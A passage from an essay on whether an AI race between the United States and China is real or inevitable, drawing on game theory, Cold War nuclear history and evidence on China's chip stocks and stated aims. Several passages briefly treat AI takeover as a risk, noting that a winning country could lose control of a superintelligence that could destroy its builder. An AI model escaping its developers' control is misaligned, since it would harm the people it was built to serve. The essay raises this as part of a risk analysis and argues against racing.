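Even a true prisoner's dilemma can allow cooperation if the players meet again. Take the original payoffs, with no disaster, and let each round count δ times as much as the one before. The weight δ is low if a country is impatient or doubts there will be another round. Suppose each country holds back until the other races, and then races forever. Continued restraint is worth

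3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A country that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, or 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2

So cooperation can last if the next round matters at least half as much as this one. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, because racing in every round is also stable. And if both countries know which round is the last, they will race in it, since nobody can punish them afterwards. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start.

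The political scientist Robert Axelrod tested what works in practice with two computer tournaments around 1980, which he described in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited game theorists to submit programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Fourteen entered the first tournament, and Tit for Tat, a very short program from the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperated on the first move and then always copied its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62, many of them designed with the first result in mind, and Tit for Tat won again.

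Tit for Tat can never outscore the opponent it is playing. It won on total points because it kept up cooperation with other cooperative programs, and aggressive ones couldn't exploit it for long. Its success depended partly on which other programs had entered, and it does badly when moves are made by mistake. If two copies play each other and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. Rival governments often misread each other, so they would need a more forgiving strategy or a way to find out what really happened.

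Axelrod's best example from outside his computer tournaments was the Western Front in the First World War. He drew on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters. In quiet sectors, British and German units that faced each other for weeks began to avoid killing each other. Gunners shelled the same places at the same hours, so the other side knew when to take cover. Snipers shot at marks on walls to show what they could do if provoked. A unit that broke the pattern could expect two or three shots back for each one it fired. The units had no signed agreement, and the generals on both sides opposed the practice.

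The generals eventually ended the truces by ordering raids on enemy trenches. A raid had to produce prisoners or casualties, so soldiers couldn't fake one as they could fake a bombardment. The truces had lasted because the men in the trenches were the ones harmed by fighting and could see what the other side was doing. They broke down when people with different incentives took over the decision whether to fight.

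A fatalist will reply that none of this applies to a race with one decisive winner. A battalion that lost five men to a treacherous raid could retaliate the next day, but a country that loses the race to superintelligence may never get another chance to respond. If the whole race is a single round, δ is zero and cooperation collapses. This is a good objection to using Tit for Tat to model the last step of the race, but it is much weaker for the years before that, when rivals buy chips, train models and release them, and each can respond to what the other has done.

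Abraham and colleagues model this situation. In each round AGI either arrives, which ends the game, or doesn't, in which case both countries earn a small return on the AI they have so far. With the earlier numbers and c at 1, a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the return is 0.3 each if both keep to the baseline pace, 0.2 each if both accelerate, and 0.4 for a country that accelerates alone. If each would respond to acceleration by accelerating permanently, then by their formula restraint is stable as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below 50 per cent. A country that speeds up this year probably won't win this year, and from next year it will be in a more dangerous race against a rival that has sped up too.

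One of the model's assumptions favors cooperation, which is that accelerating changes who gets AGI but not how soon. Countries would be more tempted to accelerate if a burst of speed could end the race before the rival noticed. Cooperation also becomes more fragile as AGI gets closer, since each round is then more likely to be the last. A fatalist can reasonably expect the worst cheating near the end, but only if the rivals know they are near the end and a single round is a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, two countries that trust each other can hold back even if they play only once. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which presents a later RAND model, finds that cooperation could also become possible as risks such as misuse and misalignment accumulate.

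### When the security dilemma is mild

After describing how states frighten each other into arming, Jervis asks, "why are we not all dead?" Much of his answer concerns how badly a state is hurt if it holds back and its rival doesn't. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may leave a stag hunt to chase a rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his friends, while a well-fed hunter can wait to see what the others do. States that can survive being cheated can also wait, and because they arm less, they alarm their neighbours less.

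After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain was an island with stable politics and could ignore most disturbances on the Continent, because it would have time to stop an aggressor once he had revealed himself. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and a population that might copy any revolution next door. It claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which Britain rejected. Austria wasn't necessarily more aggressive than Britain, since misjudging a threat was more dangerous for it.

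Americans had a similar disagreement over the hydrogen bomb around 1950. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while. Supporters thought that if the Russians got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Jervis observes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may not match how vulnerable they are.

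He also argues that the dilemma is milder if defence is easier than attack, because a state can then make itself safe without being able to conquer anyone. It is milder too if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, because a peaceful state can then arm without seeming to threaten. The most dangerous world is one where attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of weapon apart.

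AI looks bad on the second count, because the same general-purpose model can find software flaws to repair them or to exploit them. The first count depends almost entirely on whether AI can give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If a superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched, attack would have an enormous advantage, and being left behind could hardly be more dangerous. If AI strengthens armies gradually, a follower who is a year behind has time to react, as nineteenth-century Britain did.

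### Is there a prize?

Grace argued in TIME that AI differs from a classic arms race because the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the rivals to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get there by walking carefully, but one of them thinks that although the ice may break if he sprints, he can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. In her 2026 essay, Grace added that people use the word "race" to justify imposing great risks on others and not bothering to negotiate. Both justifications fail if racing isn't in the rivals' interest.

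Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, presents advocates of racing with a dilemma. If AI is like electricity or the car, there is no race worth winning. Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. A race is decisive only if AI suddenly improves itself so fast that a six-month lead becomes a gap of centuries. But then nobody would have time to correct the AI between versions, and the winner would probably lose control of it. Alexander complains that people treat AI as ordinary when someone mentions safety but as all-important when someone mentions China.

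His dilemma leaves out a middle case. AI might improve quickly enough over a year or two to give the leader a crushing military advantage, but slowly enough for the leader to keep control. Leopold Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race are hoping for roughly this. It may happen, but only if AI improves at a fairly specific speed.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) develop a similar argument in more detail in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the racers' two main assumptions, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this, and argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it could succeed. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the country that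 built it, if that country lost control of it. And if the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy the project was meant to defend.

They conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, and that checks on an agreement could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to a country, racing alone 2, a joint race 1 and being left behind 0. A country should then hold back if it thinks there is even an 11 per cent chance that its rival will. But the figure is that low only because being left behind is just slightly worse than a joint race. If being left behind is worth −20, the country must be 72 per cent sure. They assume that governments regard being at a rival's mercy as one of the worst possible outcomes,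 so the higher figure probably fits their argument better. The game is still a stag hunt in that case, but their optimism about imperfect checks is less well supported.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the racers' prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs one at a time.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
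| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Counting the dangers of a joint race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes. Reducing the value of a joint race from 2 to 1 makes the dilemma more tragic but doesn't remove it, because 1 is still better than 0. The argument depends on the two later changes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could have reached a stag hunt sooner by also applying the danger to a country that races alone, as the calculation with q does.

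Finishing first may not bring a decisive advantage. Such an advantage may require AI many generations ahead of the rival's, when the rival is only one or two behind. Well-resourced spies can steal a finished model. Stopping them required level five security on a five-level scale, and AI companies were at level two or three. A rival who is about to lose for good may resort to sabotage or missiles. A very rapid takeoff would give the leader its best chance of pulling away, but would also make it more likely to lose control of its AI. A decisive advantage is still possible, and AI might itself improve the leader's defences against theft, but it is unwise to value the prize as if whoever finished first would certainly collect it.

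Mateusz, in the forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, adds that a much stronger country can't always impose its will. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but didn't get the governments it wanted. He also argues that the United States might end a race in a better position than China and still be worse off than if there had been no race.

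In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do if it got AGI a year or two before China. Other countries would then know that AGI is possible and roughly how to build it, and they would have every reason to hurry. The United States could hack China's AI projects, bomb them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy a year of spectacular growth while China catches up. Gwern thinks people who favour racing should say which, and explain why a government would actually do it. The United States was in this position in 1945, when it had the only atomic bombs. John von Neumann, among others, wanted to use them on the Soviet Union before it built its own. Washington was never going to do that, and the monopoly lasted four years.

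### If the rival's victory would be worse

The economist James Miller answers Gwern on the racers' behalf in his book *Singularity Rising*, in a passage he quoted in a comment on Brian Tomasik's post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*. He argues that the first country with an obedient superintelligence could immediately shut down everyone else's AI projects, and that the superintelligence could work out whether that required bombing anyone. If Miller is right, the country that comes second can never catch up, and the comparison with 1945 fails because the atomic bomb couldn't prevent others from building atomic bombs.

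Ash argues that deterrence wouldn't help, because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as using it. If a rival builds one in secret and it works, the other side has nothing left to retaliate with. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* concludes from this that a rational government would ignore even a high chance of catastrophe and race, because everyone shares the risk of extinction but only the winner gets the prize.

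That last inference is wrong as it stands. A risk doesn't become smaller for a country because others share it. It can become irrelevant to the country's decision if the rival is already creating it, so that holding back wouldn't reduce it. If the rival is holding back, the racer creates the whole risk, and a government that values its citizens' lives should count all of it. If the rival is racing, the government should count the risk its own racing adds, which is the difference between r and q.

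The strongest case for racing accepts this and argues that the added risk is worth taking. Katzke and Futerman, who oppose racing, give a good example. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of it and lose everything. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese domination as equally bad. By these estimates, racing halves the chance of the worst outcome, so a government that thinks this way will race even though it believes that doing so might kill everyone.

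The arithmetic is correct, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute the inputs. The most questionable input is the assumption that being dominated is as bad as everyone dying. In the game with q and r, no level of risk makes it better to hold back against a racer if coming second is as bad as the disaster, but an extra 7.5 percentage points of risk is enough if coming second is merely unpleasant. The physicist Arthur Compton disagreed with the government in the example. Recalling the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Alexander thinks that even Xi Jinping, with a superintelligence and unlimited wealth, would have little reason to oppress anyone. That seems too hopeful about dictators, but someone who disagrees with Alexander can still think a bad government is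 better than extinction, if only because people might outlive it.

The example's 10 per cent is also too low if it covers only loss of control. Racing by the United States could provoke a Chinese attack, and Rendall and colleagues argue that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war. If these dangers add more than ten percentage points to the risk of a comparably terrible outcome from racing, then racing becomes the worse choice.

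The 20 per cent might be too high, or the United States might be able to change it, although the example treats the rival's behaviour as fixed. If an agreement, or a credible threat to sabotage a Chinese project, reduced it below 10 per cent, holding back would be better even for a government that considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they think no rival is certain to.

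## Whether the rival is really racing

Step 2 of the fatalist argument is that the rival is racing or will race anyway. The United States has acted on that belief before, and historians can now compare the belief with what the rival was doing. In two famous cases the rival had dropped out or barely started. In a third it was racing, and American restraint probably wouldn't have stopped it.

### The German bomb

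Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how good their former colleagues were, and feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, and Germany did have a head start.

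By early 1942, however, the German army had decided that a bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer. Speer offered money, but the physicists asked for so little that he stopped expecting a weapon. They kept working on a reactor, but it never sustained a chain reaction. That summer the US Army took charge of the American effort, the Manhattan Project, which grew to more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion, nearly all of it spent after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

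The Alsos mission, an American team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies across Europe to learn what progress Germany had made on an atomic bomb. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues and concluded that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to one.

The project continued, but Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos within weeks of learning that the Germans had given up on building a bomb. He is the only scientist known to have left on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that some colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some because they worried about their careers. Richard Feynman said he had joined because of the Germans but never thought to reconsider when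 they were beaten, which he came to see as immoral.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) treats the Manhattan Project as a warning to any government that tries to build AGI. If its leaders wrongly believe they are in a close race, they may take risks that make a catastrophe more likely. Rotblat's story suggests that people who join a race for a good reason may also stay in it after that reason disappears.

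### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence agencies tried to estimate how soon it would have intercontinental missiles. In December they expected the Soviets to have up to ten prototypes by mid-1959 at the latest. In August 1958 they thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". American satellites then photographed the areas where the agencies expected to find missiles. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the count soon settled at four.

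The analysts had estimated what Soviet factories could build if Moscow gave missiles top priority, but they knew very little about what it had chosen to do. Nikita Khrushchev's first intercontinental missile was huge and took hours to fuel, so he built only a few and waited for a better one. Meanwhile, he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced some of the highest estimates. President Eisenhower doubted the missile gap because spy planes had found so little, but he couldn't say so without revealing the flights.

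### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb supports the fatalist's case much better. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a weapon hundreds of times more powerful. In October a committee of scientists chaired by Robert Oppenheimer advised the Atomic Energy Commission against it, and all eight members present agreed. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the promise to depend on the Soviet response, and thought outsiders could probably detect a violator's first test without inspectors.

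The committee had considered that the Soviets might build a hydrogen bomb anyway. The majority replied that American work on one wouldn't deter them, and that atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with. President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a smaller thermonuclear weapon in 1953 and a full-scale one in 1955.

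Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the Soviet bombs who later became a dissident, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from building the hydrogen bomb, and that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. Sakharov wasn't privy to Stalin's thoughts. But he had joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb group in 1948, more than a year before Oppenheimer's committee met, so the Soviet work wasn't a response to Truman's decision. Step 2 was probably true in this case. It was true again after 1972, when the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme although the United States had given up its own.

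Even so, restraint might not have been futile. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later argued that the United States could safely have waited. By the time of the 1953 Soviet test, it had more than a thousand atomic bombs, and it could have built a hydrogen bomb soon afterwards. Waiting might have put the United States second for a while, but it would have left a chance that neither country would build the weapon, though a small one if Sakharov was right. Whether a rival will race regardless can also depend on who is in charge, and Sakharov was talking about Stalin, who died in March 1953.

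### What China says it wants

China clearly competes in AI, but Step 2 also requires that China is trying to reach AGI or superintelligence first and is determined to keep trying whatever the United States does.

China's official plans give little sign that it is racing to build AGI. In 2017 its cabinet set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but the government was then mostly interested in uses such as surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The Communist Party's leaders first mentioned AGI in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an early 2025 article written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, points out that the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". A later commentary in *People's Daily* gave it this more modest meaning, AI that can do many tasks instead of one.

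More recent documents are similar. The AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises to explore paths to AGI but commits to none in particular. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as preoccupied with spreading AI through the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. They have been willing to delay products to keep that control. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for a licence to offer it to the general public. However, a government could hold back products while hurrying research.

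The people who run China's AI companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI", and the head of Moonshot AI called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive also describes AGI as the ultimate goal, but Baidu's Robin Li thinks AGI is far off. ChinaTalk's *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* examines a Chinese ranking of AI leaders that quotes each leader once. Only two of the 26 quotations discuss AGI, and Liang's is about open-source software.

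Chinese companies work hard to keep up. Arbel and Tokson report Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, which they could use to train their own. This also shows how much the three companies still learn from the leader.

### Money and chips

In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, for AI over five years. That is $28 billion a year, and it also covers robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing, while the American Stargate project was meant to spend $100 billion a year on computing. Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years, or $17.5 billion a year, when Amazon had just spent $77.8 billion in a single year. An industry ministry programme with "AGI" among its headings aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips each, while American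 companies were building clusters of 100,000. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, largely because of comparisons like these, but warned that things could change quickly.

By late 2026 China was still far behind the United States in computing power. In *Huawei Horinger*, the research group Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images, that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November. Epoch expected that to reach 141,000 by early 2028. American companies had been building clusters of 100,000 chips since at least early 2025.

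The main reason is a shortage of chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain far behind in 2028 even if it smuggles in ten times as much of the necessary memory as China can supply. Chinese companies make up for part of the shortage by renting Nvidia's chips abroad. According to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, they still rely largely on such chips to train their best models, so a count of data centres inside China leaves out some of the computing used for that training.

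The chip shortage makes it hard to judge what China would do with more chips. ChinaTalk's believer says that China would build giant clusters if it had them. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, and scattered them among small ones. Chinese figures suggest that the scattering continues. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at the end of June at 2,185 exaflops, or 2,185 billion billion operations a second. If officials measured this at the 16-bit precision common in AI training, the total equals the capacity of roughly 2.2 million H100s, and Horinger has less than 4 per cent of it. A government in a hurry to train the world's most powerful model would probably put a larger share of its chips in one place.

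### Who promotes the story of a race

Many Americans think China is racing to AGI, though it isn't clear that it is. In "The most dangerous fiction", a chapter published in 2026, Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence to dominate the world. In The Wire China in September 2025, he and Kristy Loke wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubt that AGI is imminent, and that the real race to AGI is between American companies.

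"When the chips are down", a 2026 study by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces who has promoted the story of an AI race with China. A companion article in Transformer dates the story to the American reaction to China's 2017 AI plan. That year Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI could keep up only with billions of dollars from the government. One official eventually decided it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz carried a warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

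US officials also took up the story. Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI might be close and that the first country to get it could gain lasting dominance. In late 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, one of several calls for a race that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. Several officials under Trump doubt that AGI is near and take winning to mean that the world uses American technology. Anthropic cites the race as a reason to keep advanced chips out of China, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to sell them there.

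A claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. The Air Force had an interest in the missile gap, but a count of missiles disproved it. Critics of the race story can have awkward connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also backed groups that helped shape Biden's chip policy. Still, the evidence about China's intentions is so thin that it helps to know that many of the people describing them have a commercial interest.

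Rendall and colleagues take the same view of China in their October 2026 paper. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and nothing China says or does in public suggests to them that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They say the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip export controls. They think starting a race would be dangerous because America might lose it, it might lead to a nuclear war, and everyone might lose control of the winning AI. They recommend that the United States research AI safety and share the results even without an agreement, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

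### The case that China is racing

Others think China is racing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that DeepSeek's rise confirmed a race to AGI and that China's national government shares the goal. It also says that the United States and its allies lack a reliable system for tracking China's progress in AI, which is a reason to be less confident in its claim about DeepSeek. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that China is pursuing AGI "without looking like it", by having AI improve itself.

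Qian's argument is harder to dismiss than it would have been in 2025. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the heads of Chinese AI companies now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The warning may reflect only the journal's own view, and it didn't call for slowing down.

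The *Qiushi* article is hard to interpret, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has new reasons both to fear one and to want its own. According to the post, Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If so, they may be about where American companies were a few years ago, just before those companies began spending enormous sums.

This evidence fits a country that is following closely, mostly for commercial reasons, and could decide to race. It doesn't show that China would race regardless of what the United States did. A close follower could still reach AGI a year or two after the leader stopped. That gives fatalists a good argument against a long American pause that takes no account of China, but it doesn't rule out a shorter pause.

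### How the belief can make itself true

The previous section's stag hunt, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster, shows how a false belief can start a real race. In that game a country should hold back if it is at least 69 per cent sure that its rival will. Suppose each country is 80 per cent sure. Holding back is then worth 2.38 to each and racing 2.24, so both hold back. Then American politicians give speeches about winning, and China's confidence in American restraint falls to 60 per cent. For China, holding back is now worth 1.76 and racing 1.88, so it races. The Americans see this, conclude that they were right all along, and race too. Only the governments' expectations of each other have changed, since both still want what they wanted before.

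In a prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race would do no harm, because both countries would have raced anyway. So anyone who thinks such talk is dangerous assumes that the rivals would hold back if they trusted each other.

Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition", one that comes true because people act on it. Werner (2024) points out in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that people in Beijing also hear speeches meant for Washington. If China's leaders came to believe that whoever comes second will be permanently subjugated, they could try to catch up whatever the consequences, or try to stop everyone by disrupting production of advanced chips in Taiwan.

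Both of the imaginary races helped to start real ones. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He guessed that the Americans were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, though Stalin's spies were sending better evidence. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after the missile gap turned out to be false. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more missiles than the Americans. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said in 1967 that his country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

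The evidence for this process in AI is only suggestive. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that America's new plan for "global dominance" made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. After the United States limited sales of advanced chips, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In May 2024 it also set up a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. But that was the third such fund, and the first dates from 2014, so China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the American controls, though they may have made the effort more urgent.

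### How to tell a real race from a supposed one

Choices that would make little sense unless a rival were racing are better evidence of a race than what the rival could build or what its leaders boast about. The missile gap shows why capability and boasts aren't enough.

| What to look for | What a race to AGI would probably involve | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The state gathers them into a few giant sites | Scattered; Horinger has perhaps 4 per cent of the total |
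| Money | Spending far beyond what customers will pay for | Much of it goes to practical uses |
| Secrecy | Companies hide their best models and researchers stop publishing | Companies give many models away, with some security restrictions |
| Official statements | Leaders set AGI as a national goal | A promise to explore paths to it, and a warning in *Qiushi* |

None of these signs is conclusive. Giving models away makes little sense for a country that expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, but it also helps a follower undercut the leader's prices. Secrecy may also be growing. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China told leading figures in its AI industry to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns.

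How China uses imported chips could provide a more direct test. The United States has agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chips, with conditions. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of them would give China more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Gathering a large share of them into one enormous cluster would support ChinaTalk's believer, while sending them to cloud companies around the country would support the sceptic. The drawback of this test is that the chips would also help China race.

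Testing whether China would race "anyway" means watching how it responds to American decisions. If it speeds up after each American announcement, it is reacting, and American restraint might slow it down. If its big decisions come first, as Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb did, Sakharov's pessimism is more likely to apply. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* suggests that a government AGI project's own intelligence division track how much electricity Chinese data centres use, how far smuggling undermines chip export controls, and which companies and researchers matter most. A giant data centre is at least as easy to see from space as a missile base. Progress in self-improving software would be much harder to see, and if China were relying on that to reach AGI with modest hardware, the country might look much as it does now.

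## Nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War is the hardest test of step 3, the claim that rivals can't reach, check and keep an agreement to hold back. The United States and the Soviet Union each aimed thousands of nuclear weapons at the other, and each expected the other to cheat. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and for the next seventeen years the two countries accepted hardly any binding limits on their nuclear weapons. They then began to sign treaties, some of which lasted for decades.

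### Nine years to a test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb about a thousand times as powerful as the atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima. Radioactive ash fell on people in the Marshall Islands and on the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Over the next few years scientists found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in milk and in children's teeth.

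In the summer of 1958 scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and agreed that a network of about 180 monitoring posts could detect most nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate a complete ban. But new American data suggested that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. The United States therefore wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor, but Soviet leaders thought the inspectors would be spies.

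The Soviet Union started testing again in September 1961, and the next month it exploded the largest bomb ever built. The United States resumed too, and in 1962 the two countries carried out about 175 tests, more than in any other year.

That October, the Cuban missile crisis brought the two countries close to nuclear war. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), Khrushchev's failure in Cuba persuaded him that confrontation was no longer useful. In December he offered to allow two or three inspections a year, which he believed an American negotiator had said would be enough. The Americans at first wanted at least eight, then came down to seven. Khrushchev had already talked his colleagues into accepting three, felt he had been made to look foolish, and refused to go higher.

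Three and seven sound close enough to split the difference, but they could give quite different chances of catching a cheat. Suppose instruments record 100 tremors a year that might be explosions, and inspectors visit k of them at random. If ten of the tremors are secret tests, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(90, k)/C(100, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Three inspections give a 27 per cent chance, seven give 53 per cent and twenty give 90 per cent. If there is only one secret test, even seven inspections find it just 7 per cent of the time. Real inspectors would do better, since they would go to the most suspicious tremors first. But to the Soviets, every extra visit was another chance for foreigners to look around.

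Kennedy announced new talks on 10 June 1963 and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others didn't. On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It does not provide for inspectors, because each country could detect such tests from outside the other's territory with aircraft, listening stations and satellites.

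In 1959, 1961 and 1962, Western governments offered a ban that would have exempted underground tests, and Moscow turned it down each time. So the agreement had to wait for Khrushchev to change his mind, not for better instruments to detect tests.

### What the test ban left running

Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again. Fallout declined, although France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty is still in force.

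The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did little to slow the arms race. The two superpowers had reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which they couldn't check and which their weapons designers cared about most. Both carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground, and continued until the early 1990s. They used these tests to develop the compact warheads that later allowed one missile to carry several. Kennedy had won over his generals by promising them a vigorous underground programme, and McNamara told the Senate that the ban might even increase American superiority, since the United States was better at testing underground.

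### How many countries would get the bomb

Four countries had nuclear weapons in 1963, and Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 by 1975. Cameron reports that McNamara named eight more that could soon get them: West Germany, China, India, Japan, Australia, South Africa, Sweden and Israel. Nine countries have them now: the original four, China, India and Israel from McNamara's list, and Pakistan and North Korea, which he didn't name. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990, and the other four countries on the list never built any.

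China's first test, in October 1964, showed that a poor country could build a bomb. Washington feared that it would lose influence if many countries did the same, and that a regional nuclear war might draw in both superpowers. Moscow had similar worries and especially feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. The main obstacle to a nonproliferation treaty was an American plan for a fleet of missile-armed ships that West Germans would help to crew and control. In late 1966 the Americans dropped the plan. In return, the Soviets stopped insisting on wording that would have outlawed NATO's existing arrangements, under which allied crews trained to deliver American bombs in wartime.

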